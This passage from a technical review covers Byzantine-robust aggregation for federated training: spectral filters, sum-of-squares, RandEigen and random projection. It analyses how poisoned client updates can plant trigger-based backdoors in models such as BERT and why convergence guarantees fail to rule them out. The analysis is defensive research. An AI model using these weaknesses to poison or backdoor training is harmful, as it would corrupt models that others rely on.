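Removing only the vectors that are certain to be false would not be enough to eliminate the dimension from the bound. Diakonikolas and Kane trace the idea of removing outliers along the top eigenvector to earlier work on learning linear classifiers from corrupted data, which used this cautious rule and had an error that grew logarithmically with the dimension.

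Byzantine clients can try to mislead the filter by placing a few decoy vectors far out on both sides of the mean. The decoys create a direction with large variance but no shift, while the clients' other vectors pull the average in a perpendicular direction. Because of this attack, Lai and colleagues halve the space instead of relying on the direction of largest variance. The filter handles the attack by running repeatedly, removing the decoys first and then finding the next direction.

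The server can carry out step 4 in several ways. It can draw one random number between zero and the highest score and remove every vector whose score is at least that number. Deciding independently whether to remove each vector is more reliable and makes the probability of failure exponentially small in the number of false vectors. A third version uses no randomness and reduces each vector's weight in proportion to its score instead of removing it. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, this version is slower in practice and may need as many rounds as there are false vectors, whereas the randomised filter usually finished in a handful of rounds on real data.

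The server needs a rough estimate of how much honest vectors vary. If its value for σ² is four times too high, the guaranteed error doubles, and if the value is too low, the filter keeps discarding honest vectors. The error bound in every direction also depends on the largest directional variance, even where honest vectors hardly differ. If they have variance 100 along one axis and 1 along all others, false vectors can shift the average along a low-variance axis until the variance there reaches the threshold of about 210. The server could avoid this by rescaling the axes first if it had the honest covariance matrix.

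### Stability

To estimate the mean of the distribution behind the honest vectors, statisticians need the honest sample to resemble that distribution in every direction, even after an adversary or the filter has removed some of it. Diakonikolas and Kane call this condition stability. For a distribution with mean μ and variance 1 in every direction, a set of vectors is (ε, δ)-stable if every subset with at least a share 1 − ε of the vectors satisfies two conditions along every direction:

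- the subset's mean is within δ of μ
- the subset's average squared distance from μ is within δ²/ε of 1

If the honest set is stable, a filter can estimate μ with an error of order δ. Under bounded covariance, δ is of order √ε. For sub-Gaussian vectors, it is of order ε√log(1/ε), because removing their few extreme values changes the mean and variance very little. The server can therefore stop filtering when the variance is only slightly above 1. With 5 percent Byzantine clients and a variance threshold of 1.2, identical false vectors can shift the average by at most about 0.11, compared with 0.25 for a threshold of 2.1.

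For Gaussian data, the server can also use a deterministic filter. It counts the vectors beyond various distances along v and compares each count with the number expected for a Gaussian. If there are far too many beyond some distance, it removes all of them. This doesn't work if only the variance is bounded, since honest vectors may then also lie far out.

A sample can be stable only if it is large compared with the dimension. Suppose there are 100 honest vectors, each with 10,000 independent coordinates of variance 1. Each vector has length about 100, and any two are nearly perpendicular. Along the direction of any one vector, that vector alone contributes its squared length divided by the sample size, about 100²/100 = 100, to the variance, although the true variance is 1. For n Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, the largest directional variance in the sample is about (1 + √(d/n))², which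 is 121 here. Reducing it to 1.21 would take a million vectors.

A 10,000-dimensional space contains so many directions that one always fits 100 vectors by chance. The number of clearly different directions grows exponentially with d, so the chance of a misleading sample along any given direction has to be exponentially small in d, which requires n to grow at least in proportion to d. With fewer vectors, the server has to raise its threshold to avoid discarding honest vectors, which lets the false ones shift the average further.

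### Regret minimisation and sum-of-squares

Other methods besides the filter can find a set of vectors with a small variance. The 2016 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues also gave a method based on convex programming. It searches directly for suitable weights but relies on the ellipsoid algorithm, a slow general-purpose procedure. Two later approaches differ from the filter mainly when nearly half the clients are Byzantine.

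Regret minimisation treats the problem as a repeated game. In each round the server finds the direction of largest weighted variance and lowers every vector's weight in proportion to its score. It then adjusts the weights so that they sum to 1 and none exceeds 1/((1 − ε)n). A theorem from online learning guarantees that, over many rounds, these changing weights do nearly as well as the best fixed weights. Equal weights on the honest vectors would give a small variance in every direction, so the server must eventually find weights that give a variance almost as small. Before the first round, the server has to discard very distant vectors, because they would force it to change the weights in tiny steps.

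Sum-of-squares methods write the problem as a system of polynomial equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the vectors of a hypothetical clean dataset, which must have bounded variance and match a fraction 1 − ε of the received vectors. Any solution shares at least a fraction 1 − 2ε of its vectors with the true honest data. Two datasets with bounded variance and a large overlap must have similar means, so the mean of any solution is a good estimate. Solving such systems exactly is intractable in general, but the server can solve a relaxed version in polynomial time. The relaxation keeps the guarantee if the proof that the means are close uses only simple algebraic steps, essentially the fact that sums of squares are never negative.

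*Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) gives such a proof for every ε below one half. Under bounded covariance, the estimator's error is of order σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)), and its square depends on f and n in the same way as the lower bound f/(n − 2f). Chen, Sridharan and Steurer compare this error with those of the best filter and the original regret-minimisation method. The table gives the three rates for σ = 1, without constant factors or the sampling term.

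| Method | Error | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral filter | √ε/(1 − 2ε) | 0.40 | 6.7 |
| Regret minimisation | √ε/(1 − 2ε)^(3/2) | 0.44 | 21 |
| Sum-of-squares | √(ε/(1 − 2ε)) | 0.35 | 2.1 |

With 10 percent Byzantine clients, the choice between a filter and regret minimisation hardly affects the error, so running time matters more. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, put the server's work at about εn²d³ operations for a filter and (n + d³)d for regret minimisation, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also point to more elaborate versions that need only about nd operations, as the median does. The variant of regret minimisation they analyse has a guarantee only for ε below one third, although Chen and colleagues say the original's guarantee extends to one half.

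Sum-of-squares also takes polynomial time, but it relies on semidefinite programming, an optimisation over whole matrices. A 2018 paper on a practical filter described the semidefinite programs proposed for a related robust problem as infeasible for matrices with more than about a hundred rows. Sum-of-squares is therefore mostly of theoretical interest for gradient aggregation. It shows that polynomial-time methods can achieve the best possible error right up to the breakdown point.

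### The filter in practice

The original filter was often too conservative to remove any outliers when Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) implemented it directly in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*. They tightened the analysis so that the filter needs far fewer samples, and they made the cut-off adaptive. The program tries different cut-offs until it discards between 0.5 and 1.5 times the assumed share of outliers.

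They then tested it on Gaussian data with 10 percent false points in 100 to 400 dimensions, using 1,000 times as many samples as dimensions. They measured how much worse each estimate was than the average of the honest points alone. This excess error grew steadily with the dimension for the plain average, the geometric median, simple pruning of distant points, and RANSAC, which relies on random subsets of the data. The filter's estimate was almost as good as the honest average at every dimension tested, and Lai and colleagues' method came second.

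In a second test, they estimated the covariance matrix in 10 to 100 dimensions from data in which 5 percent of the points were false. In the higher dimensions, the filter's excess error was about 0.0001, compared with 0.1 to 2 for Lai and colleagues' method.

These tests confirm that the error need not grow with the dimension when samples are plentiful. They are weaker evidence of how the filter would perform against an adversary that knows the method, because the false points came from a few fixed distributions and were not optimised against it. The filter was also given the correct value of ε.

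Filters can also remove genuine data that is unusual, as a test on real data showed. An earlier study had found that the two main directions of genetic variation among nearly 1,400 Europeans reproduce a rough map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues added false points to a 20-dimensional version of the data, which destroyed the map, and the filter largely restored it. But it also removed some real people's data, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset contained only four people from Turkey, so they looked like outliers. In federated training, a filter could likewise exclude honest clients with unusual data, and the finished model would then learn little from them.

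### Filters in federated training

Zhu and colleagues used these estimators in place of the average in each round of federated training. Their theory assumes that each of the n clients holds m examples, that all honest examples come from the same distribution, and that the gradient of a single example has a variance of at most σ² in any direction. A client that averages m such gradients sends a vector with a variance of at most σ²/m in any direction, so a filter can reduce the Byzantine part of the error to about σ√(ε/m).

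For strongly convex losses, the next table compares bounds on how far the final model can be from the best one, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The last column evaluates each bound with σ = 1, a million clients with 1,000 examples each, 10,000 parameters and 5 percent Byzantine clients.

| Aggregator | Proven error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean | √(εd/m + d²/(nm)) | 0.77 |
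| Filter with a guarantee for every ε < 1/2 | √(ε/m + d²/(nm)) | 0.32 |
| Filter tuned for the best rate | √(ε/m + d/(nm)) | 0.008 |
| Lower bound for any method | √(ε/m + d/(nm)) | 0.008 |

The filter whose guarantee holds for every ε below one half gains little in this example because the d² in its sampling term dominates. This term comes from the proof. Clients reuse the same examples in every round, so the parameters come to depend on the data, and the guarantee has to hold at every θ that training might reach. The number of such θ that the proof has to cover grows exponentially with d. In the first analysis of the filter, this multiplies the sampling term by another factor of √d. A different threshold avoids the extra factor, but Zhu and colleagues could prove this version's guarantee only for Byzantine shares below some unspecified constant. They left open whether one efficient method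 can have both the best rate and the best breakdown point.

The error in the table does not shrink with more rounds of training. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with an analysis of client momentum in which the error vanishes over time. That analysis assumes that clients draw fresh examples in every round, while Zhu and colleagues give each client a fixed dataset, which limits how much noise momentum can average out.

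The assumption that clients share one distribution is the main limitation for large models trained on users' data. If real differences between clients, which do not shrink as m grows, add a variance of 0.01 along some direction, the honest variance there rises from 0.001 to 0.011 in the example. The filter still works, since the variance inequality holds for any list of vectors, but Byzantine clients can cause an error of about √(0.05 · 0.011) ≈ 0.023 instead of 0.007.

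Zhu and colleagues tested their methods on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing. They distributed the images at random among 100 clients, 20 of which were malicious, and trained a small convolutional network. The filter and regret minimisation reached good accuracy under all the attacks, but each older rule failed under at least one. The trimmed mean, for example, failed under an attack designed for it and under one that manipulates the model updates directly. Averaging the vectors in random buckets before filtering improves the rate in theory, but it made the results worse in these experiments.

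The filter that Zhu and colleagues tested differs from the one in the theorem. Finding the direction of largest variance for the whole network took too much computation, so they cut each layer into blocks of 1,000 parameters and filtered each block separately. The errors of the blocks add up as coordinate errors do for a median. With K blocks, the total error can be √K times the error of one block, or about 32 times for a million parameters split into 1,000 blocks. Each block also had ten times as many coordinates as there were clients, while stability requires far more clients than that. The experiment is evidence that filters withstand several known attacks when clients have similar data, but it does not test whether the error is independent of the dimension.

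*High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Zhao and Wan, 2023) extends the filter to cases where most clients may be Byzantine. No method can handle such cases from the clients' vectors alone, so the server also has a small clean dataset. The filter scores vectors along several directions at once and stops when only a few directions with a large variance remain. The server uses its clean data in those directions and the average of the remaining vectors in all others. The clean dataset is too small to estimate a gradient accurately in thousands of directions, but it may be large enough for a few.

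The adversary must not know the clean data. Otherwise it could replace half of the honest vectors with their reflections through the clean data's mean. The server would then see two symmetrical clusters and could not tell which was honest, so it would gain no information from the clients' vectors beyond what it already has from its own data.

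## Can these filters work with billions of parameters and few clients?

The sample bounds for spectral filters assume more clients than parameters, but large-model training has far more parameters than clients. In the largest test by Lee and colleagues, 20 clients fine-tuned BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters, or nearly seven million per client. A billion-parameter model trained on 3,000 phones per round would still have over 300,000 parameters per phone. Having so few clients weakens the filters' guarantee, but it also means they need much less computation than the usual estimates imply.

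### What remains of the dimension-free guarantee

With h honest clients, the total variance is at most h − 1 times the largest directional variance, however many parameters the model has. A dimension-free bound of order √(ε · largest directional variance) can therefore improve on one of order √(ε · total variance) by a factor of at most √(h − 1). With 20 clients, one of them Byzantine, √(h − 1) is about 4.2, while the square root of BERT's parameter count is over 11,000.

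Suppose a model has a billion parameters, there are 1,000 honest clients and a Byzantine share of 5 percent, and the honest vectors are independent Gaussian draws with variance 1 in every direction. The total variance is about 10⁹, so the first kind of bound is √(0.05 · 10⁹) ≈ 7,070, ignoring constants. The dimension-free bound would be only 0.22 if it used the distribution's largest directional variance, which is 1. But it uses the variance of the thousand honest vectors that the server receives, which is about a million along their widest direction, so the bound is √(0.05 · 10⁶) ≈ 224. The formula has no separate factor of d, but the variance in it depends on d.

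The sampling noise in the honest mean is about √(d/h) = 1,000. The filter's bound is less than a quarter of this noise, while the bound from the total variance is seven times the noise. This comparison makes the filter look somewhat better than it is, because sampling noise tends to cancel over many rounds and a Byzantine error may not.

No estimator with optimal accuracy on clean data could do much better, since the lower bound by Iverson and colleagues, of order √(εd/n), is about 218 in this example. So when parameters greatly outnumber clients and the noise is evenly spread, an ordinary filter's error is already of the same order as the lower bound.

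### Filters with too little data

The filter also needs a suitable threshold, and the usual formula for setting it fails when data are scarce. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested about a dozen estimators on Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction. The comparison below uses 500-dimensional data in which 10 percent of the points were false. Errors are distances from the true mean, averaged over five runs.

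| Method | Error with 500 points | Error with 200 points | Time with 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.47 | 2.74 | under 0.001 s |
| Spectral filter, usual threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 | 0.5 s |
| Spectral filter, corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 | 0.2 s |
| Filter that scores many directions at once, usual threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 | 2.7 s |
| The same filter, corrected threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.7 s |
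| Repeated halving of the dimension | 1.14 | 1.76 | 0.8 s |
| Semidefinite program, corrected threshold | 1.17 | 1.67 | 1,183 s |

With the usual threshold, both filters did far worse than no defence at all. For a false share of 10 percent, that threshold is 1 + 0.3 · log(10) ≈ 1.7. But in a clean sample of 500 Gaussian points in 500 dimensions, the largest directional variance is about 4, and with 200 points about 6.7. The filter takes any variance above the threshold as a sign of false points, so it keeps deleting honest ones.

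The correction accounts for the variance that a small sample shows by chance. Anderson and Phillips replace the threshold with

(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²

where t is a safety margin, which they set to 10. This gives about 6 for 500 points and 10.8 for 200. With many more points than dimensions, the added terms vanish. The corrected filters come close to the best result one can expect, because the average of the honest points alone would have an error of about 1.05 with 500 points and 1.67 with 200.

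In other tests, Anderson and Phillips placed the false points in a tight cluster about as far from the mean as a typical honest point. The corrected filters again nearly matched the average of the honest points. The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median did considerably worse, and seemed to do worse than even the plain average when many points were false. No method noticeably beat the plain average on clean data or when the adversary could only delete honest points.

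These tests use as few as 20 points in 500 dimensions, or 25 dimensions per point. A billion-parameter model with 1,000 clients has a million dimensions per client. The short formula above is proven only for up to 16 dimensions per point. A longer version without that restriction gives a threshold of about 1.07 million for such a model, slightly above the variance of a million that honest vectors would have.

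The harder problem is that a server does not know the variance of honest gradients. Anderson and Phillips estimated it from the average squared distance to the sample mean and rescaled the data, which worked when the variance was the same in every direction. They warn that underestimating the variance may be worse than overestimating it, because honest data fail the test and the filter never stops pruning. Real gradients may also vary much more in some directions than in others, and then neither √(d/n) nor the parameter count is the right guide to the sampling error. The expected squared error of a plain average is the total variance divided by the number of points. If the total variance stayed at 100 however large the model became, 1,000 clients would reduce the sampling noise to about 0.3.

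### Finding the direction of largest variance

A server cannot run a filter on a large model by computing the full covariance matrix. For a billion parameters, the matrix has 10¹⁸ entries and takes up four exabytes at four bytes per entry. The vectors from 1,000 clients take up only four terabytes, or two at half precision. Plain averaging needs far less memory, because the server can add each vector to a running total and then discard it.

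But the filter needs only the direction of largest variance and each client's distance from the mean along it, not the whole matrix. Power iteration finds this direction, starting from a random vector v. The server computes the inner product of v with each client's deviation from the mean, multiplies each deviation by its inner product, and adds up the results. The sum, scaled to length 1, is the next v. Each repetition stretches v most along the direction of largest variance, so v turns towards it. A repetition takes about 2·n·d multiplications for n clients and d parameters.

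When clients are few, the server can instead compute an n-by-n table of the inner products between the clients' deviations. The direction of largest variance is a weighted sum of the deviations, so the server has to find only n weights instead of d coordinates. Let a be the table's leading eigenvector, scaled to length 1, and let λ be the largest directional variance. The squared distance of client i along the direction is then

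n · λ · aᵢ²

which is the score the filter needs. After removing a client, the server deletes one row and one column and recentres the table using the numbers already in it. It goes back to the long vectors only once, to average the ones that remain.

| Method | Multiplications | With 1,000 clients and 10⁹ parameters | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full covariance matrix | nd² | 10²¹ | 4 exabytes |
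| Power iteration, per step | 2nd | 2 × 10¹² | 4 gigabytes |
| Table of inner products | n²d | 10¹⁵ | 4 megabytes |

At 10¹⁴ multiplications per second, computing the matrix would take nearly four months, computing the table ten seconds, and a step of power iteration a fiftieth of a second. In practice, reading terabytes of client vectors may take longer than the arithmetic. Lee and colleagues say earlier filters need nd² operations or more and memory of order d². That is true of programs that build the matrix, but a program can compute the same scores from the table instead.

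### Filtering in blocks

The filters that Zhu and colleagues tested work on blocks of 1,000 coordinates instead of using such a table. Lee and colleagues timed these filters at about 35 seconds per training step with blocks of this size and 263 seconds with blocks of 5,000, so large blocks quickly become impractical.

Filtering in blocks can also lose the dimension-free guarantee, because the errors of m blocks can add up to √m times the error of one. With a billion parameters in blocks of 1,000, √m is 1,000. A filter that works on whole vectors avoids this factor if the honest noise is uncorrelated between blocks, because the whole vectors then have no larger directional variance than the most variable block. With few clients, the factor is also limited to √(h − 1), where h is the number of honest vectors, because those vectors have at most h − 1 uncorrelated directions.

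The loss from filtering in blocks can also be much smaller. If the noise is the same in every direction, each block of 1,000 coordinates has a largest directional variance of about 4 among 1,000 honest clients. Over a million blocks, the bound is √(0.05 · 4 · 10⁶) ≈ 447, twice the 224 for whole vectors. The loss therefore depends on how the honest gradients vary. Researchers have already exploited this weakness of block filtering against practical filters.

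### RandEigen

Lee and colleagues' method, RandEigen, filters whole vectors and does not require the honest variance, but the server must still supply an estimate of the Byzantine share ε.

1. Multiply every client's vector by the same random matrix, which shortens it from d numbers to k. Lee and colleagues set k to 100 times the logarithm of d, which is about 1,250 for their image models and 1,900 for BERT if the logarithm is natural. With high probability, such a random projection roughly preserves the distances between vectors.
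2. Use power iteration on the short vectors to estimate the direction of largest variance and the variance along it.
3. Stop if this variance has changed by no more than one part in 100,000 since the previous round, if at most (1 − 5ε)n clients remain, or after 2εn rounds.
4. Otherwise, remove each client with a probability equal to its distance from the mean along that direction, divided by the largest such distance. Go back to step 2.
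5. Average the original, full-length vectors of the clients that remain.

The stopping rule replaces the threshold. It relies on the largest variance falling while the filter removes harmful vectors and settling once they are gone. But with 100 clients, removing one vector will usually change the variance by far more than one part in 100,000, so the limits on rounds and removals probably end most runs. At a Byzantine share ε of 20 percent, (1 − 5ε)n is zero, so the limit on removals no longer protects any client's vector from being removed.

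In the first round, the server has nothing to compare the variance with, so it always removes some clients, even if all are honest. If the distances of 100 honest clients follow a bell curve, the average distance is about 0.3 times the largest, and a single round discards roughly 30 clients.

The proof assumes that ε is below 1/12 and that the honest vectors are stable. Lee and colleagues define stability relative to the mean and variance of the honest vectors themselves, so any list of vectors satisfies it. For example, removing up to 5/12 of the vectors moves their mean by at most 0.85 standard deviations, while the condition allows about 4.5. Stability is a demanding condition only when a small sample has to represent a distribution.

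The resulting bound is very loose. It puts the expected error at no more than

√20 · (2/ε + 2)

times the largest directional standard deviation of the honest vectors. That is about 188 for 5 percent Byzantine clients and about 900 for 1 percent, so the bound gets worse as the attack gets weaker. The trimmed mean has a better guarantee at this scale. With 95 honest clients out of 100, the total variance is at most 94 times the largest directional variance, and the trimmed mean's proven error is therefore at most about 5.8 in the same units. RandEigen's bound does not contain d, but with so few clients it promises less than the simple rule it is meant to replace.

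The random projection makes each client's removal probability approximate. According to the theorem, the error is less than about 0.11, except with a probability of at most 8/d^0.225, where d is the number of parameters. This upper limit is 12 percent for BERT and 48 percent for an image model with 262,000 parameters.

RandEigen was about 15 times faster than the blockwise filter with 1,000 dimensions and over 300 times faster with about 9,000. But the comparison does not include the table of inner products, which is exact. For n clients and d dimensions, computing the table takes n²d multiplications, while projecting to k dimensions takes ndk. By this count, the table takes about 12 times fewer multiplications than the projection for 100 clients and 94 times fewer for 20. The projection takes fewer only when a server has more than about 2,000 clients.

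### How RandEigen performed

Lee and colleagues trained small image classifiers with 100 clients for 100 steps, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They also fine-tuned BERT with 20 clients for 20 steps to tell positive from negative sentences. The table compares accuracy without an attack to accuracy when 20 percent of the clients are Byzantine and carry out an attack designed to defeat filters.

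| Task | RandEigen | Blockwise filter | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no attack | 94.5% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Digits, attacked | 93.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Clothing, no attack | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| Clothing, attacked | 76.8% | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| BERT, no attack | 92.5% | 92.9% | 94.5% |
| BERT, attacked | 92.7% | 43.7% | 44.8% |

Without an attack, RandEigen lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. It also defended against a backdoor attack on BERT, in which Byzantine clients try to make the model misread any sentence that contains a hidden trigger. The attack succeeded every time against plain averaging, 9 percent of the time against the blockwise filter and 7 percent of the time against RandEigen. The two filters usually performed about equally well against older attacks. RandEigen still worked when up to a third of the clients were Byzantine, a far larger share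 than the theory covers.

The large gap under the specialised attack is harder to interpret. Unlike the blockwise filter, RandEigen treats each vector whole, and it also uses a different stopping rule. Lee and colleagues credit both differences for the gap, but the experiment does not separate their effects. The attack was also designed to defeat earlier filters, and none of the tests used an attack designed to defeat RandEigen.

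The BERT test also shows little about dimension. With 16 honest clients, the dimension-free bound can be at most 3.9 times smaller than one based on the total variance. The reported timings are weak evidence that running time grows in proportion to model size up to BERT's scale. The BERT run, with 134 million parameters and 20 clients, involves about 100 times as many numbers as the digits run, with 262,000 parameters and 100 clients. Yet Lee and colleagues report 1.6 seconds per step for BERT and 2.5 for the digits. Two of the blockwise filter's three times for BERT are also identical to its times for the digits, to a hundredth of a second.

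### Random projection for other aggregators

*Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same shortcut to rules that compare whole vectors by distance, including Krum and the geometric median. The server projects all vectors to a few thousand dimensions, runs the rule on the projected vectors to get a weight for each client, and averages the original vectors with these weights. The method does not suit a coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean, because projection mixes the coordinates.

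The client vectors span at most n dimensions. For a tolerance a between 0 and 1, Zuo and colleagues use a theorem that guarantees that the squared length of every vector in this span changes by at most a factor of 1 ± a. The number of projected dimensions this requires grows with n/a² and does not depend on d. The bound on the squared Byzantine error then rises by a factor of

(1 + a) / (1 − a)

They describe the speed-up as almost free, but in theory it loosens the error bound at their settings of 50 clients, 100 rounds and 4,096 projected dimensions. If the theorem is to hold in every round with 99 percent probability, a is about 0.55, and the bound on the squared error rises 3.5-fold. With 1,024 dimensions the theorem gives no guarantee, although accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs was about the same.

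On that dataset, with 10 percent of the clients sending random noise, projection cut the server's time for Krum from 7.9 seconds to 0.07, and for the geometric median from 0.96 to 0.11. Accuracy usually changed by only a few points in either direction. Bulyan, another distance-based rule, had the largest losses when 30 percent of the clients were Byzantine. Under one attack on a 200-class image dataset, its accuracy fell from 49.7 to 42.7 percent. When a rule failed to converge without projection, it nearly always failed with projection too.

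Zuo and colleagues say their method takes order nd operations, the same order as reading the vectors once, but this leaves out a large constant. An eighth of the entries in their projection matrix are non-zero, so the method takes about 512 operations for each coordinate of each vector. Computing all the inner products between 50 clients' vectors takes only 50 operations per coordinate of each vector, and the server can calculate every distance from those inner products. The measured speed-up probably comes more from how efficiently the software carries out the operations than from how many there are.

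Projection makes these rules faster but not more accurate, so a projected geometric median has the same weakness in high dimensions as an ordinary one. Zuo and colleagues did not test spectral filters, but their theorem suggests that projection would work for them too. If projection roughly preserves the length of every weighted sum of client vectors, it also roughly preserves the variance along every direction those vectors span.

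### Sharing fewer parameters

A server can also shrink the problem by having clients share only part of the model. If each client sends 10 million numbers instead of a billion, the vectors of 1,000 clients take 40 gigabytes instead of four terabytes. With the same variance per coordinate, the sampling noise falls from 1,000 to 100 and the filter's bound from 224 to about 22.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) divides the model in a way that also reduces the differences between honest clients. All clients share a representation, the part of the model that turns an input into a list of useful features. Each client keeps its own head, a linear layer that turns the features into a prediction. For example, phone keyboards could learn grammar in the shared representation, and each could learn its user's name in its own head.

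In every round, each client holds the shared representation fixed and fits its head to its own data. It then computes the gradient for the representation on a second batch and sends a running average of these gradients to the server, which combines the clients' averages with a robust aggregator. If the representation is right, every client can fit its data with a suitable head, and honest clients no longer need different changes to the representation. In ordinary robust training, such differences cause the permanent plateau of order κG².

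Toso and colleagues prove that the plateau disappears under their assumptions. Apart from terms that vanish as training continues, their bound on the squared gradient is of order

κ · (d_rep / (m · h) + d_head / m) · σ²

where d_rep and d_head are the numbers of parameters in the representation and in one head, m is the number of examples per client and σ² is the noise in the labels. More data per client therefore reduces the error that Byzantine clients can cause, which it cannot do when clients with real differences have to share a single model.

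The size of the shared part still matters. With 1,000 honest clients and 1,000 examples each, the first fraction is 1,000 if the shared representation has a billion parameters and 10 if it has 10 million. The theorem does not limit the size of the shared part, so the savings in memory and computation depend on how the designer divides the model.

The assumptions are strong. A single representation must fit all honest clients exactly, apart from random noise, and each client must find its best head in every round using fresh data. The analysis also applies only near the correct representation, and it requires every small change in the shared parameters to affect the predictions. Large neural networks often violate this condition because many of their parameters are redundant. The method also produces a separate model for each client, which suits keyboard prediction better than a general-purpose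 chatbot.

### Misjudging the number of Byzantine clients

Most of these methods need an estimate, f̂, of the number of Byzantine clients, f. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) studies what happens when f̂ is wrong.

If f̂ is too low, there may be no protection. A trimmed mean that discards three values at each end cannot remove four huge values, and the one that remains can move the average arbitrarily far. Chen and colleagues prove that when f̂ is too low, training can diverge for any fixed learning rate, even on simple losses.

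If f̂ is too high, the server loses accuracy because it has to be ready to ignore honest clients. In the earlier example of ninety zeros and ten ones, a server that allows for ten Byzantine clients must return 0. If all hundred clients are in fact honest, the true mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.09, so the squared error is a ninth of the variance, although nobody has attacked. For the general case, Chen and colleagues prove that

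κ ≥ f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

and that Krum after nearest-neighbour mixing achieves this up to a constant factor. With 100 clients, five of them Byzantine, the lower bound is 0.06 for a correct estimate, 0.27 for an estimate of 20 and 0.73 for an estimate of 40. The plateau in training rises in the same proportion.

The test was to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients and a trimmed mean. Byzantine clients sent random noise, a crude attack. The table shows the final accuracy.

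| Values discarded at each end | No Byzantine clients, similar data | No Byzantine clients, very different data | Four Byzantine clients, similar data | Four Byzantine clients, very different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 65.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 51.9% | 25.7% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 48.5% | 75.8% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 77.9% | 43.4% | 74.0% | 43.7% |

Underestimating f by one ruined the model, while overestimating it by three lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points with similar data and 11 with very different data. When clients differed a lot, discarding four values at each end reduced accuracy from 65.6 to 48.5 percent even without an attack. By contrast, the filters that Anderson and Phillips found best did not depend strongly on the assumed share of false points, as long as it was not too low.

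A server that samples its clients has to overestimate f even if it knows the true share of Byzantine clients in the population. Suppose 5 percent of enrolled clients are Byzantine and the server draws 20 at random in each of 1,000 rounds. On average, one of the 20 is Byzantine, but there is a 28 percent chance that at least one round contains more than five. To reduce this chance to about 3 percent, the server has to set f to six in every round. In a typical round with one Byzantine client, the lower bound on κ is then 6/13, or 0.46, about eight times what it would be if the server knew the exact number in that round.

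## Does a small error in each average protect the finished model?

Even a good aggregator with a correct estimate of f leaves a small error in every round. The convergence theorems show that these errors do limited harm to the average loss on honest clients' data. The theorems mostly do not cover how the model behaves on particular inputs, which also matters to anyone who deploys it.

### Three aims of protection

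The server's operator may want the model to have a low loss on the honest clients' data as a whole. They may also want it to stay accurate on a particular class of inputs, such as messages written in one dialect, or to have no backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase.

Lee and colleagues report the model's accuracy for attacks on overall performance. For targeted attacks and backdoors, they also report the attack success rate, the share of targeted or triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. They add the second measure because an attacker who plants a backdoor usually wants to keep accuracy high to avoid suspicion.

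The convergence theorems bound the honest mean gradient, so they address only the first aim. If one input in a million contains a trigger and the loss on that input rises by 10, the average loss rises by only 0.00001. If the honest data do not contain the trigger, two models that differ only in their response to it have the same honest loss, so no bound on that loss can rule out the backdoor. Failure on a whole class of inputs is easier to notice, but if the class makes up 1 percent of the data, getting all of them wrong lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point.

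Strongly convex losses are an exception. They have a single lowest point, and a model whose loss is close to the minimum must have parameters close to the optimum. It therefore behaves almost like the honestly trained model on any input of ordinary size, with or without a trigger. This argument does not apply to neural networks, because they have many parameter settings with the same loss.

A defence can also harm the second aim by itself. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, point out that removing suspicious clients may leave few examples with certain labels. Giving the remaining clients equal weight can then lower accuracy on those labels. They propose learning the weights together with the model, but their guarantee again covers convergence to the neighbourhood of an optimum, not accuracy on any one label.

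### How small errors accumulate

Suppose the aggregator's error has length b in every round and the Byzantine clients can always point it in the same direction. With a learning rate γ, T steps move the model along that direction by

γb + γb + … + γb = γTb

For γ = 0.1, b = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the displacement is 10. Errors of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel, leaving a typical displacement of γb√T, which is 0.1.

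The sum leaves out the honest gradient, which pushes back if the displacement raises the honest loss. Let s be the displacement, and let the honest loss along this direction be λs²/2, where λ is the curvature. Each step changes s by γ(b − λs), so after T steps

s = (b/λ) · (1 − (1 − γλ)ᵀ)

| Curvature λ | Displacement after 10,000 steps | Rise in honest loss | Length of honest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
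| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 6.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 0.00001 | 9.95 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The honest gradient never exceeds b, so all four rows satisfy the convergence theorem, but the displacement varies across them by a factor of a thousand. Along a flat direction, the gradient from honest data does not push the model back.

The example is a simplification. Many flat directions in a neural network affect no output, so a large displacement along them may be harmless. An attacker needs a direction that changes the response to the trigger but not to ordinary inputs, and that direction may shift as the model learns. The error the attacker can cause also changes from round to round, and in some rounds the server may not select any Byzantine clients. So the sum shows only that a small error per round does not rule out a backdoor, not that an attacker can always create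 one. Lee and colleagues note that some attacks might bias each step only slightly and still achieve a malicious goal overall, and they place such attacks outside the scope of their defence.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

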